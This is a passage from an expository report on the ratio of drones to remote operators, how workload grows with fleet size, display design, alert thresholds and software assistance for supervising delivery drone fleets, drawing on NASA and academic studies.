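For the 100 drones in the example, the model gives a 67% chance that every operator is busy when a problem arises if there is one operator, 17% if there are two, 3% if there are three and 0.5% if there are four. A company could therefore justify a ratio of 1:100 or 1:25 for the same drones. If it chose the safer ratio, it would pay four people who were each busy a sixth of the time.

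Most of the inputs are easy to measure. A company can count problems per flight hour and time how long operators take to handle them. It should record the whole spread of times, because variation lengthens queues. If every problem took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long. The company also needs to know how long each kind of problem can wait and whether problems arrive independently.

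### When one storm affects every drone

Problems on different drones are often linked. Drones in the same area share the same weather, and drones from the same company share a radio network, a navigation system and software. Bad weather or a fault in a shared system can affect all of them at once.

Suppose a storm gives each of 50 drones a separate problem in the same minute. If the operator spends two minutes on each, the second drone waits 2 minutes, the third waits 4 and the last waits 98. The last drone's battery would run out before then. If each drone had ten minutes of flying time left, the operator could deal with about five, and the other 45 would have to depend on what the software could handle on its own.

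Such an event barely changes the average problem rate. In a 30-day month, with 50 drones in the air for 15 hours a day, the assumed rate gives about 4,500 ordinary problems. One storm adds 50, or about 1%. A company could measure its problem rate accurately, use it to choose a sensible ratio of drones to operators, and still have far too few operators on the worst day. Robotaxi companies face the same difficulty, and in San Francisco a backlog of help requests left cars waiting.

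Hiring enough operators for the worst case is expensive. Five operators sharing the 50 drones would reach the last one after 18 minutes, and reaching it within two minutes would take 25 operators. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out how to staff a remote support centre for automated cars when requests come in large batches. A car approaching an uncertain situation creates a batch deliberately by sending several simulated futures to several people at once. The researchers point out that the mathematics also applies to disasters. In their analysis, the number of staff needed grows in proportion to batch size, but they still found remote support much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car.

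A country could have enough remote operators for ordinary demand but far too few for an emergency. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites Goodall's estimate of the remote staff the United States would need if every car drove itself. Assuming one request per 397 hours of driving and five minutes per request, 19,072 operators working in shifts would be enough. But about 11.5 million cars are on the road at an average moment, so even if all the operators worked at once, there would be only one for about every 600 cars. They could not drive all the cars away if an emergency stopped the whole fleet.

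If the operator can instead send all 50 drones home with one two-minute instruction, no drone waits longer than two minutes for an answer. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding robot swarms, explains this in terms of fan-out: spreading one command over many robots reduces the interaction time for each, so the operator's work no longer grows in proportion to the number of robots.

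This works only if the same command suits every drone. In a storm, some drones may have enough battery to return while others should land, and bringing them all back at once creates the launch-site congestion described earlier. Software could group the drones and propose a command for each group, leaving the operator with perhaps three decisions instead of 50.

To allow for correlated problems, a company should find out how many drones each shared cause could affect at once and, more importantly, how many of those could land safely without any instruction. If all of them could, the operator's queue is an inconvenience, but if only half could, no realistic number of operators would be able to handle the rest.

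### Workload that grows more slowly than the fleet

Even when nothing goes wrong, an operator has to watch the drones, and a queue doesn't count this work. Adams and colleagues modelled it for their experiment with Wing's pilots, based on the average number of drones that were actually in the air in each condition. They used IMPRINT Pro, a program that simulates people's tasks and estimates workload, the demand on their attention and effort. The program adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone. Adams and colleagues thought this wrong for drones that fly themselves, because the operator watches the airspace and the fleet as a whole instead of managing each aircraft. They replaced the straight line with a logarithm:

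w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload, a is the workload of watching one drone, n is the number of drones, and ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount every time n doubles. The rate r controls how fast workload grows, and Adams and colleagues set it to 0.5.

Their quietest condition had an average of 27 drones in the air and their busiest had 76. The term in brackets is about 2.65 for 27 drones and 3.17 for 76, so predicted workload rises by about 20%. If workload were proportional to the number of drones, it would nearly triple.

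The formula assumes that workload is proportional to the time needed to search the screen, and that search time grows more slowly than the number of drones on it. Slower growth is plausible if a drone in trouble turns red, or if the operator can take in a cluster of drones at a glance. It is much less plausible if the operator has to read each drone's battery level, since reading 76 numbers takes almost three times as long as reading 27.

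Adams and colleagues compared several values of r for an ordinary delivery shift and chose 0.5 based on Adams's earlier work, not on data from Wing's pilots. That work included a military research programme and ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a project Adams also led, which modelled one person supervising up to 100 delivery drones. The project's review of about 100 earlier papers found groups of only 2 to 20 vehicles and no field studies resembling the operations that companies have in mind. There was therefore little evidence for estimating r for a fleet of 76.

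The small effect of fleet size in the model is therefore an assumption rather than a finding. A later modelling study by Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess also concluded that the number of aircraft had little effect on workload, and that other visual and mental demands explained more of the changes in it. That study comes from the same university as the Wing study and shares authors with it, so it isn't independent confirmation.

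In routine operation, going from the smaller fleets of about 30 drones to the largest raised the model's predicted workload from 67 to 83. Keeping the small fleet but adding two unexpected crewed aircraft, one soon after the other, raised it from 67 to 102. Part of that increase comes from the model treating the two encounters as separate tasks, but the result supports the researchers' view that events in the airspace can matter more than the number of drones.

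Adams and colleagues used a workload scale on which 60 or more counts as overload. The model predicted averages of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the largest, but the pilots' measured workload generally stayed in the normal range. The measurements supported the predicted small difference between fleets better than the predicted level of workload, though six pilots are too few to be sure about either.

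To set a ratio with the formula, researchers would first have to estimate a and r from operators supervising fleets of several sizes on the screens they use at work. They would also have to find the workload at which operators start to miss things, because the formula doesn't include one. Under the formula, supervising 1,000 drones is only about 35% more work than supervising 100.

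## What information the operator needs and how screens present it

An operator can take in 76 drones at a glance only if the screen makes the few that need attention stand out. Drones can send far more data than anyone could read, so designers must choose what to show, in what form and when.

### Working back from decisions

Designers often choose what information to show the operator by using goal-directed task analysis, in which they start from the operator's decisions and work back to the information those decisions need. Debra Jones and Mica Endsley, the engineer who proposed the three levels of situation awareness, describe the method in Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005).

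Analysts begin with the operator's overall goal and divide it into main goals, usually three to six, and then into subgoals. For a delivery operator, the main goals might be keeping drones clear of other aircraft, keeping them out of dangerous weather, protecting people on the ground and getting orders delivered. The analysts phrase the decisions within each subgoal as questions, then list what the operator must perceive, understand and anticipate to answer each one.

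An ordinary task analysis lists what people do with their current equipment. New software could make a task such as opening a weather page unnecessary, but the operator would still need to know whether the wind will exceed the drone's limit. Because such needs don't depend on the equipment, analysts include information that the operator would ideally have, even if no current sensor provides it.

Most of the content comes from interviews. Analysts read the manuals, interview experts one at a time, draft a chart, ask more experts to correct it, and then have a larger group check the result. Experts often ask for raw data such as altitude, so the interviewer asks why they need it. If they want to know the aircraft's height above the ground, the screen should show that height directly.

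The method has two weaknesses for drone delivery. Its charts leave out priorities, because these change with the situation, so designers can't use the charts alone to decide what should be largest on the screen. The method also relies on experts, but few people have experience supervising 50 drones in a storm.

### When to pause launches

"Should I pause all launches?" is a yes/no question, which Jones and Endsley wouldn't normally count as a decision. A better version is "How will conditions over the next 20 minutes affect drones that haven't taken off yet?" An invented analysis, which real operators would need to correct, might list the following:

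- **Level 1, perceiving:** wind, gusts, rain and cloud height at the launch sites and along the routes, and the age of each report; the number of drones in the air and due to launch; crewed aircraft and closed airspace; free landing pads; any drones that have turned back or lost their link.
- **Level 2, understanding:** how close the wind is to the drone's limit; which launch sites and routes it affects; whether several drones' problems have the same cause; how much spare battery the drones in the air have.
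- **Level 3, anticipating:** when the wind will pass the limit; whether a drone launched now would be home by then; whether there would be enough free pads if every drone came back; how long a pause would last.

Each level of situation awareness calls for a different display. "Wind 17 knots" supports the first level, and "3 knots below limit" supports the second. For the third, software could show the latest launch time, calculated by subtracting the flight time and a safety reserve from the time the wind is expected to reach the limit. If that time is 14:40, the flight takes ten minutes and the reserve is three minutes, launches must stop by 14:27.

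Displaying a deadline might have helped the Wing pilots who were slow to act on the text weather report, but the deadline would be only as accurate as the forecast. The wind readings should also be easy to check, so that an operator who sees drones struggling at 14:15 can find out that the forecast was wrong.

### Requirements for the whole job

In *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations*, Smith, Sadler and colleagues (2021) took ten experts with flying experience through slides of a control station designed by NASA and Uber. The slides showed scenarios in which one operator supervised nine food-delivery drones over San Diego. The experts asked for more information about batteries, weather, terrain, other aircraft, and each drone's speed, height and health. They gave the availability of information a median rating of 5 out of 7, compared with 6 for workload and 6 for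 the time available. The workload and time ratings mean little because the experts viewed the slides at a leisurely pace and never controlled anything.

Pankok, Bass and colleagues (2017), in *Considerations of Unmanned Aircraft System Procedures & Control Stations*, studied fixed-wing drones heavier than 55 pounds. They found that remote pilots need much the same information as onboard pilots, plus some extra details, including terrain, obstacles near the ground and height above ground. Pilots of these drones need these details mainly during take-off and landing, but a delivery drone spends its whole flight near the ground.

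The table below combines these requests with the contingencies described earlier. The division into levels is approximate.

| Subject | Perceive | Understand | Anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | How many drones are flying, waiting, charging or in trouble | Which problems have the same cause | How many will be flying in ten minutes, and how many pads will be free |
| Position | Location, height and speed | Distance from the planned path | Where the drone will be in a minute |
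| Battery | Charge and rate of use | Charge to spare after the flight home | When the drone can no longer get home |
| Intent | Current mode and next waypoint | Whether the drone has changed its plan, and why | Its route and landing place |
| Link | Signal strength and age of the last message | Whether a command will get through | Where the link may fail, and what the drone will do then |
| Crewed traffic | Position, height, speed and source of the data | Which drones' paths it crosses | When it will be closest, and how close |
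| Weather | Wind, gusts, rain, cloud and visibility | Margin before the drone's limits | When and where conditions will pass those limits |
| Ground hazards | Terrain, cranes, power lines, roads and crowds | Which of them are on or under the route | Who would be at risk if the drone came down |
| Landing sites | Location, and whether each is clear | Which sites each drone can reach | Whether a site will still be clear on arrival |
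| Automation and sensors | What is working, degraded or switched off | Which hazards the drone can no longer detect or avoid | What the software will do next, and when it will need help |

Designers could easily overlook the last row, because a drone whose aircraft-detecting camera has failed looks the same on a map as one with a working camera. The failure may not affect the drone's flight until it meets a helicopter that isn't broadcasting its position.

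The screen should convert the heights of the drone and nearby aircraft to one measure and show the difference between them. Pilots usually give altitude above sea level, but delivery companies plan by height above the ground. Where the ground is 600 feet above sea level, a helicopter 900 feet above sea level and a drone 300 feet above the ground are at the same height. An operator who saw only "900" and "300" could think the two aircraft were safely apart.

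### What pilots aboard can feel and hear

A pilot aboard an aircraft gets some of this information without any display. Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, quotes a remote pilot whose aircraft had a stuck throttle. It kept climbing past its commanded altitude, and the pilot didn't notice until it was 300 feet too high. Someone aboard would probably have felt the climb. Another remote pilot apparently didn't know that the aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed.

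Pilots flying beyond visual line of sight also don't normally hear the aircraft live, according to *Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2019), a study of how sound and pictures affect remote pilots' performance. Even a camera may give only what Hobbs calls a "soda straw" view. A pilot aboard can notice movement at the edge of vision while looking elsewhere, but a remote operator can't see anything outside the camera's view or on a closed tab.

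Pilots aboard also use the view and the motion to check their instruments, as Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues point out in *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*. This check is probably the most serious loss for a delivery operator, who doesn't fly by hand and so has little use for the feel of the controls. If a height sensor is wrong, the screen will show the wrong height and the operator will have nothing else to check it against.

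Hobbs suggests giving remote pilots more sounds, vibrations and graphics, but says researchers still need to find out which would help most. Live sound from every motor would be useless to an operator supervising 50 drones, so software could compare each motor's vibration with its normal level and flag a difference. It could also show the gap between what the operator or flight plan commanded and what the drone is doing. An operator would notice a stuck throttle sooner from "Commanded 200 feet, now 260 and climbing" than from "260 feet" alone.

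### NASA's MPATH ground station

NASA adapted MPATH from QGroundControl, a widely used open-source program, to study how people supervise drones remotely. A map fills most of the screen, and panels on the right show the drone's condition, its flight data and the state of its automation. The operator can collapse or rearrange the panels.

Two panels cover the automation, one for software that steers round other aircraft and closed areas and one for software that picks an emergency landing site. When everything is connected, MPATH draws the drone's new route, marks safe and unsafe directions with coloured bands around the drone, and lists the three best landing sites.

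In 2021 and 2022, six NASA operators each made 17 simulated flights with MPATH, and seven operators took part in real flights with observers in the field. Each operator controlled one drone at a time. In these tests the drones couldn't send the automation's data to the ground station, so most of the new features had nothing to display. Operators complained that they couldn't tell where a drone was heading after it changed course, or which emergency site it had selected. They also suggested adding coloured direction bands, which MPATH already had. A company that wants its operators to see the automation's planned route and emergency site therefore needs drones that transmit this data.

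The operators rated MPATH highly for ease of use but somewhat lower for the quality of its information, and were least satisfied with its error messages. To find the drone's height, they had to look from the map to a separate number, and they could miss a change while looking elsewhere. They asked for height and climb rate beside the drone's symbol, a side view of the flight, and a return command they could give in less than five seconds.

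In a later trial, one researcher used MPATH to control two drones, one real and one simulated. The researcher wanted to switch between them with one click, to know more about the unselected drone, and to confirm which drone was selected before sending any command. Politowicz and colleagues recommend both quick commands and this confirmation, although confirming could slow the commands. A button labeled "Return drone 17" might satisfy both recommendations, since the operator could check the drone's number while pressing it.

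These results come from a few NASA staff, many of whom already knew QGroundControl. They are good evidence of what this screen lacked, but weak evidence about supervising a fleet.

### Marking old and missing data

One MPATH operator didn't realize until after the flight that the link had been lost. Another noticed but was told this was normal. Operators had traffic information on two screens and weren't sure which to trust. They asked to see where the data for each aircraft came from and when it had last been updated.

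An old position is dangerous because it looks like a current one on the map. The possible error is roughly the aircraft's speed multiplied by the age of the data. After ten seconds without an update, a helicopter flying at 62 m/s could be 620 metres from its displayed position, and a drone flying at 30 m/s could be 300 metres away. The map could fade the symbol as the data age, print the age beside it, and show the possible error as a circle that grows until new data arrive.

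FleetScape, the experimental headset display for building inspection, similarly draws the estimated satellite-navigation error, up to three metres, around each miniature drone. When the error exceeds one metre, it marks the signal as lost, and any drone that isn't already on its way home stops and waits for the operator.

An empty patch of map can mean that no aircraft is there, that an aircraft there isn't broadcasting its position, or that the receiver has failed. The software can't always distinguish the first two, but it can shade the areas where it has no working receiver. When wind speed data is missing, a blank or a zero could be mistaken for calm weather, so the screen should show "no data since 14:12" instead.

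When a drone loses its link, the screen needs to show more than a grey symbol. Hobbs divides such an event into three stages. First, the drone continues with its last command while a timer runs, because many interruptions are brief. If the link doesn't return in time, the drone starts its lost-link procedure. When the link returns, the pilot takes over again and must make sure that commands entered during the interruption don't cause a sudden change.

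The operator needs to know which stage the drone has reached and how long remains before the next. Hobbs suggests a countdown to the next stage for air traffic controllers, and a delivery operator could use one too. The map should show the last confirmed position and the expected route in different styles so that the operator doesn't mistake a prediction for an observation.

Hobbs knew of no published studies on how best to show pilots the current and predicted strength of the link. Some pilots used a "snowy" camera picture as a warning of a weak link, but Wing's operators get no live video, so they lack that cue.

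### What can stay hidden

Showing everything in the table for 50 drones would fill the screen with hundreds of items. Comments from Smith and colleagues' experts included both "You can't have too much information" and a request for a display that the operator could take in at a glance without deciphering every word. An interface could meet both requests by keeping some items always visible and letting the operator call up the rest.

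Pankok and colleagues sorted information by how readily available it had to be, and recommended always displaying some of it. For a delivery fleet, a workable rule is to always show the information that lets the operator notice when a drone or the whole fleet needs attention. Details that matter only after the operator has picked a drone can appear after a click.

| Always visible | On request |
|---|---|
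| Every drone's position, and a count of those in trouble | Exact speed and the full list of waypoints |
| Drones short of battery for the flight home | Battery level of drones with plenty to spare |
| Crewed aircraft near any route | Identity and past track of distant aircraft |
| Margin before the weather limits | Full weather reports and forecasts |
| Lost links, old data and failed safety systems | Signal history and details of healthy systems |
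| Number of landing sites available | Map and condition of each site |
| | Camera pictures and order details |

Hiding healthy values works only to the extent that the software detects problems. If it classifies a drifting drone as healthy, the operator won't see the evidence until they happen to select that drone. This is a reason to show some unprocessed information, such as a short trail behind every drone, so that the operator can notice an odd path even when no alert appears.

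Screens should hide lost-link plans only with care. One of Hobbs's pilots described an aircraft whose plan was safe at take-off but would later have sent it through terrain. The crew discovered this only when handing over to the next shift. Hobbs cites research suggesting that pilots may have to update such plans as often as every ten minutes. With 50 drones, that would mean one check every 12 seconds. Delivery flights are much shorter than the one the pilot described, and their plans may not need updating, but no operator could check the plans of a large fleet by hand. Software has to check them and show only those that have become unsafe.

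### Maps, cameras, summaries and timelines

A map with a list of aircraft is the most familiar layout. Scheff (2021), in *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)*, tested one that NASA had designed for delivery drones, with a map in the middle and lists of drones, tasks, alerts and flight data at the sides. Aviation experts first supervised 12 simulated drones over San Diego and mainly used the map to follow them. With 100 drones, they relied more on the lists and paid attention mostly to drones with problems. They felt confident they could handle the problems with either number of drones, but each scenario contained only two problems, and confidence is weak evidence of how well operators perform.

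A map suits the helicopter example because it shows at once which drones are nearby, but it is worse at showing height. In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022) asked pilots to reroute simulated drones around airspace that had suddenly closed. The pilots worked from home and told a researcher what to enter. They nearly always avoided the closed airspace and rated the displays as sufficient. When terrain was also in the way, they often had to send a drone more than one new route, whereas a sideways change usually took one. Changing height may be harder to plan anyway, but a flat map probably made it harder still. Holmqvist and Olsson's sea-rescue prototype adds a side view of each route and colours red any stretch where the drone could hit something.

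Separate camera feeds are useful when the purpose of the flight is to get pictures. In the same prototype, each rescue drone has a column with its map, camera picture and flight data. Seven columns fit on the screen, and with eight to ten drones the layout changes to a grid. With 50 delivery drones, the operator would see 50 small pictures of rooftops, and a downward-facing camera would not show a helicopter approaching from the side. A single picture at the right moment could still be valuable if it showed a child in the delivery area or, as in Richmond, a swimming pool under the parcel.

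A fleet summary replaces individual drones with groups, such as "48 normal, 1 returning, 1 link lost", and the operator opens a group to see the details. This format handles large fleets best, but an operator looking closely at one drone may lose track of the rest. Early versions of FleetScape automatically centred on the selected drone and followed it. Pilots said this disrupted their view of the wider mission, so the designers switched to a gentler zoom with a marker above the drone.

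The station that Smith and colleagues tested had a map on one screen and, on another, a row for each drone showing its battery level and its progress through the delivery. A timeline of predicted events could also show that two drones will need attention in the same minute, or that 12 will be landing when a storm arrives. It can't show where the drones are, and a helicopter won't appear on it until the software has predicted a conflict.

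For a fleet of 50, a sensible screen would probably combine a large map, a list sorted by urgency and a timeline of the next ten minutes, and show a camera picture only on request. This is a judgement based on what each layout can show, because none of the NASA studies compared layouts. Experiments have examined where Wing's delivery pilots look.

### FleetScape and the limits of a three-dimensional table

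FleetScape has more detailed published results than the other displays. It shows a miniature city on a virtual table in the real room, with small drones flying around the buildings. It also shows the drones' routes, the areas still to inspect and the data collected so far. A flat map, a status list and the selected drone's camera picture appear beside the table. The operator can let a drone fly itself, give it new waypoints or pilot it by hand.

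Xu and colleagues tested it with six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed in Singapore. Each pilot had seven minutes to inspect five simulated buildings in each of three sessions, which used 5, 10 and 15 drones in varying order. The pilots launched drones after charging, rerouted them and took over when satellite navigation failed. The researchers paused the simulation three times in each session, hid the display and asked about the drones and the progress of the inspection. A score of 1 means every answer was right.

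| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of inspection progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

With larger fleets, pilots still understood the inspection fairly well but knew much less about the condition of individual drones. Most of this drop occurred as the fleet grew from 5 to 10 drones. One pilot said that five would be comfortable in the real world and that 15 was only for a simulator. The study had six pilots and their scores varied widely, so a larger study could easily produce different figures.

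Some of the differences may also come from the test itself. Pilots' scores for naming the buildings where drones were working rose from 0.65 to 0.80. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to the display, but with 15 drones and only five buildings, naming all five would often have been a good answer. Part of the fall in points covered per drone was also unavoidable, because at the rate per drone achieved with ten drones, 15 would have covered 573 points, and the buildings had only 532.

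The study also had no group using an ordinary screen, so it can't show that the table improved anyone's awareness. The table would probably help delivery operators less than inspection operators. Inspection drones fly close to walls at many different heights, where a three-dimensional view is useful. Delivery drones fly up to six miles from their launch site, so the map must cover an area about 12 miles across. On a table one metre wide, a drone at 375 feet would be only 6 millimetres above the surface. Designers could exaggerate the height, but then distances between aircraft would look wrong.

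The fleet sizes don't apply to delivery either. FleetScape's pilots had to reroute drones and sometimes fly them by hand, which Wing's operators don't do, so a delivery operator may well manage more than ten drones. But seven busy minutes can't show how well someone would watch a quiet fleet for a whole shift, or how comfortable the headset would be by the end.

The ways the pilots coped probably do carry over. Like Scheff's experts, they turned to handling exceptions as the fleet grew. They had trouble selecting moving drones in crowded parts of the table, so they used the status list instead. They also asked to control drones in groups, one for each building. A delivery company could group drones by launch site or by the weather ahead of them, which would suit the group commands suggested earlier for storms.

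## Alerts, explanations and help from software or colleagues

An operator who handles only exceptions depends on software to detect them. If the software raises an alert at the slightest sign of trouble, the operator will spend much of the day checking drones that have no fault, but if it requires strong evidence, it will miss some real faults.

### Setting an alert threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, describes this trade-off. Suppose a program turns each drone's motor vibration into a fault score. Healthy motors score 0 on average and failing motors score 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Some healthy motors will score higher than some failing ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. If a motor is failing, an alert is a hit and no alert is a miss. If it is healthy, an alert is a false alarm and no alert is a correct rejection.

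The detector's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Here it is 4, which is very good. A better sensor would raise it, but moving the threshold only reduces misses by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

Assume that one flight in a thousand has a failing motor. Out of 10,000 flights, 10 have failing motors and 9,990 have healthy ones:

| Alert when the score passes | Failing motors detected, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
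|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1,585 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 227 | 4% |
| 3 | 8.4 | 13 | 38% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 94% |

With a threshold of 2, the detector correctly classifies 98% of failing motors and 98% of healthy ones, but only one alert in 24 is real. Healthy flights are so much more common that the 2% misclassified produce 23 false alerts for every detected failure. Ignoring this difference in frequency is called the base-rate fallacy.

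The best threshold also depends on what each kind of error costs. To keep the average cost as low as possible, the software should alert when:

likelihood ratio > (healthy flights / failing flights) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a score is with a failing motor than with a healthy one. It is 1 at a score of 2 and about 55 at a score of 3. A threshold of 2 is therefore right if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 3 is right if it is about 18 times as bad. Missing a motor failure over a busy road could easily be 1,000 times as bad as a needless check, but missing a drone that is crooked on its charging pad could not be that much worse than one.

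### What false alarms do to the response

The formula treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but the hundredth does more harm than the first because people stop believing the alerts. An operator with 50 drones supervises about 2,400 ten-minute flights in an eight-hour shift. A threshold of 2 would produce about 57 alerts, two or three of them real. Checking them at two minutes each would take nearly a quarter of the shift.

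After enough false alarms, people respond more slowly, check less carefully or ignore the alert altogether. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. They also distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when no alert sounds. False alarms mostly reduce compliance, while failures to alert mostly reduce reliance.

Operators can therefore catch more faults with a less sensitive setting. If they acted on every alert at a threshold of 3, they would deal with 8.4 of the 10 failing motors. To deal with as many at a threshold of 2, they would have to act on at least 86% of alerts, even though 23 out of 24 alerts would be false.

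Analysts in security centres check alerts about possible cyberattacks, and nearly all of these alerts can be false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation in which only about one in 10,000 daily alerts came from a real attack. The survey treats the share of alerts on which nobody ever makes a decision as one measure of alert fatigue, which a delivery company could also track.

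Designers can also reduce false alarms by collecting more evidence before interrupting the operator. The drone system in *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) waits until three camera frames in a row pass the threshold, which takes a tenth of a second, before warning its operator that animals are becoming nervous. If errors in different frames were independent, a 2% false-alarm rate per frame would fall to eight in a million, but a shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause one in the next.

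*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated searches for missing people that used two confidence thresholds for drone sightings. If a drone's confidence was above the higher threshold, it stopped and waited for the operator to check the sighting. If its confidence was between the two, it looked more closely by itself while the operator received an alert that expired if nobody answered it. The drone dropped the sighting if the closer look didn't raise its confidence enough.

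Software can also take into account whether a person could help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes an exploring robot that predicts how well it will manage alone and how useful a person would be. The robot covered 73 square metres per alert, compared with 50 with a fixed threshold, and people reported a lower workload. A delivery drone using this approach would not require an immediate response to a motor failure seconds from the ground, when its operator would have no time to help.

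### One storm, one alert

Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-UAS HITL* that NASA's early requirements for detect-and-avoid alerts assumed one aircraft per pilot. In a fleet, one operator receives alerts from many drones. If 50 drones each send an alert about gusts from the same storm, the operator could easily miss an alert about a helicopter.

Software can group alerts by type, place and time. Fifty wind alerts from neighbouring routes in the same minute would become one that reads "Gusts above limit, 50 drones: 41 returning, 6 landing, 3 need a decision". The operator could open it to see the individual drones. Grouping by time alone would be dangerous, because a drone whose motor failed during the storm would be hidden in the wind alert. Any drone that has a different fault or needs a different command should keep its own alert.

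Ranking the remaining alerts by the time left for a useful command works better than ranking them by arrival time. Suppose three alerts arrived in this order: a drone needs straightening on its pad, a storm requires a launch pause within six minutes, and a helicopter is 40 seconds from a drone. An operator who took them in that order, at two minutes each, would reach the helicopter alert more than three minutes too late. However, ranking by deadline also puts problems that nobody can solve in time at the top. The drone should handle those itself, and the screen should just report what it did.

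If nobody answers an alert, the software can escalate it. For a battery that will run too low in four minutes, the software might show a silent alert first, add a sound after one minute, and notify a colleague after two. After three minutes, the drone would turn back by itself. This last step must leave enough time for the drone to get home, so designers must schedule the steps by counting back from the deadline.

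An operator can listen to only one spoken alert at a time. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) asked 114 people to watch 24 changing numbers from four simulated delivery drones and click on any that became critical. Before each 17-second scene, participants read a briefing that covered either most or only a few of the coming problems. One voice assistant named every problem in full, in the order they occurred. The other left out what the listener could work out from the briefing, so "drone 3, battery low" might become "battery low".

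The full alerts took 1.5 to 3 times as long to speak as the short ones. People understood the short alerts almost as reliably. They also found more problems when the assistant used short alerts, and they did not report greater mental demand. The advantage was largest when the briefing had covered few of the problems, because the assistant used the time it saved to announce unexpected ones.

But this assistant had exact information about what each participant had read. In a control room, it would have to estimate what the operator remembered, and with 50 drones flying, a wrong estimate could lead the operator to check the wrong drone's battery. The experiment also used a plain grid with no colours or highlighting, so speech mattered more than it would with a well-designed screen.

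### Explaining what a drone has done

When a drone turns back by itself, the operator needs to know why before deciding whether to overrule it. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tested ways to explain such decisions in a simulated search with four drones. The drones changed course or speed by themselves when they detected something such as mist or a person.

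In the first design, a label beside the drone named the event and a separate box explained the response. The researchers showed recordings to 26 students who knew drone software, and 83% of them couldn't understand or check all the events that happened at once. The researchers then tried four changes:

- Information clustering put the explanation and the relevant camera frames in the same box.
- Uncertainty prioritisation showed the full box only when the drone had low confidence in its decision. Otherwise a coloured border marked the drone as acting by itself.
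- Event-action pairs put the event and the drone's response together beside its symbol on the map, for instance mist and "flying lower and slower".
- Failure avoidance made an icon and a short text blink when a drone needed someone to take manual control.

In the main study, 78 crowd workers each watched one of five 90-second recordings, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. When two drones reacted at once, 64% of the workers given the minimal explanation understood both events and responses, compared with 48% of those given the detailed one. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang attribute the gain to the event-action pairs, but the minimal version also left out operational details, so brevity alone might explain it. The difference is also only two or three people, since about 16 workers watched each recording.

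Workload was clearly higher when two events happened at once. Median workload was 66 and 72.5 in the two recordings with one event, and 86 and 84.5 in the two just compared, which had two events each. The shorter explanation didn't reduce it, since the 86 came from the minimal version. A fifth recording also had two events, but its median was only 74. Its viewers didn't need to look from the map to the camera pictures to check what was happening, so much of the extra work may come from checking explanations rather than reading them.

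Over 80% of workers looked at the video, or wanted to, when there was one event, but only about 20% looked at both videos when two happened at once. Explanations can make people too ready to accept a mistake, and five of the seven experts accepted a drone's report of a person who wasn't there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend limiting explanations to four critical pieces of information and making the evidence easy to check when the drone's confidence is low. A delivery drone's explanation could be limited to "Drone 17: gusts above limit, returning, home in 3 minutes".

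A display can sometimes explain a decision without words. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers judged AI agents using a display that marked the aircraft each agent had treated as relevant. They checked whether the agent had picked the right aircraft and whether its plan suited those aircraft, and often concluded that the agent fell short of good controlling. A delivery map could highlight the helicopter that made a drone divert. If it highlighted the wrong helicopter, the operator would have a good reason to step in.

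### Software assistants

Unlike an explanation, an assistant does part of the operator's work or recommends what to do. NASA's 2022 simulation of suddenly closed airspace, *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, compared manual with automated rerouting and varied how many drones the closure affected. With automation, pilots responded faster, chose more efficient routes and reported significantly lower workload. Their success rate was already high without automation and did not improve with it. The simulation is therefore evidence that automated rerouting saves effort, but the task was too easy to show whether it prevents failures.

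NASA's 2024 mission-risk assistant directed the pilot's attention. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots supervise four simulated drones over a wildfire, with and without the assistant. It showed a risk score from 0 to 100 and a short graph of recent changes, and sent a chat message when the score changed. At a score of 50, it recommended a ready-made command, which the pilot could accept, change or ignore. Pilots could type "why" to get the reasons, though several would have preferred to see them without asking.

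In one scenario, a single drone's battery drained too fast, and in another, worsening visibility affected all four drones. With the assistant, all ten pilots acted in both scenarios. Without it, only two acted on the battery problem and five on the weather. In the weather scenario, the pilots who acted took an average of 34 seconds to give a command with the assistant and 67 seconds without it. One command could send the recommended action to every drone.

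Despite these large differences in behaviour, the pilots' ratings of workload, awareness and trust didn't differ significantly. People who never notice a draining battery have little reason to rate their awareness poorly. The comparison favours the assistant, because pilots without it had to spot the problems themselves. An ordinary low-battery alarm might have achieved much of the same benefit. The researchers also scripted the risk scores to match real events, so the study left out the false alarms that a working system would produce.

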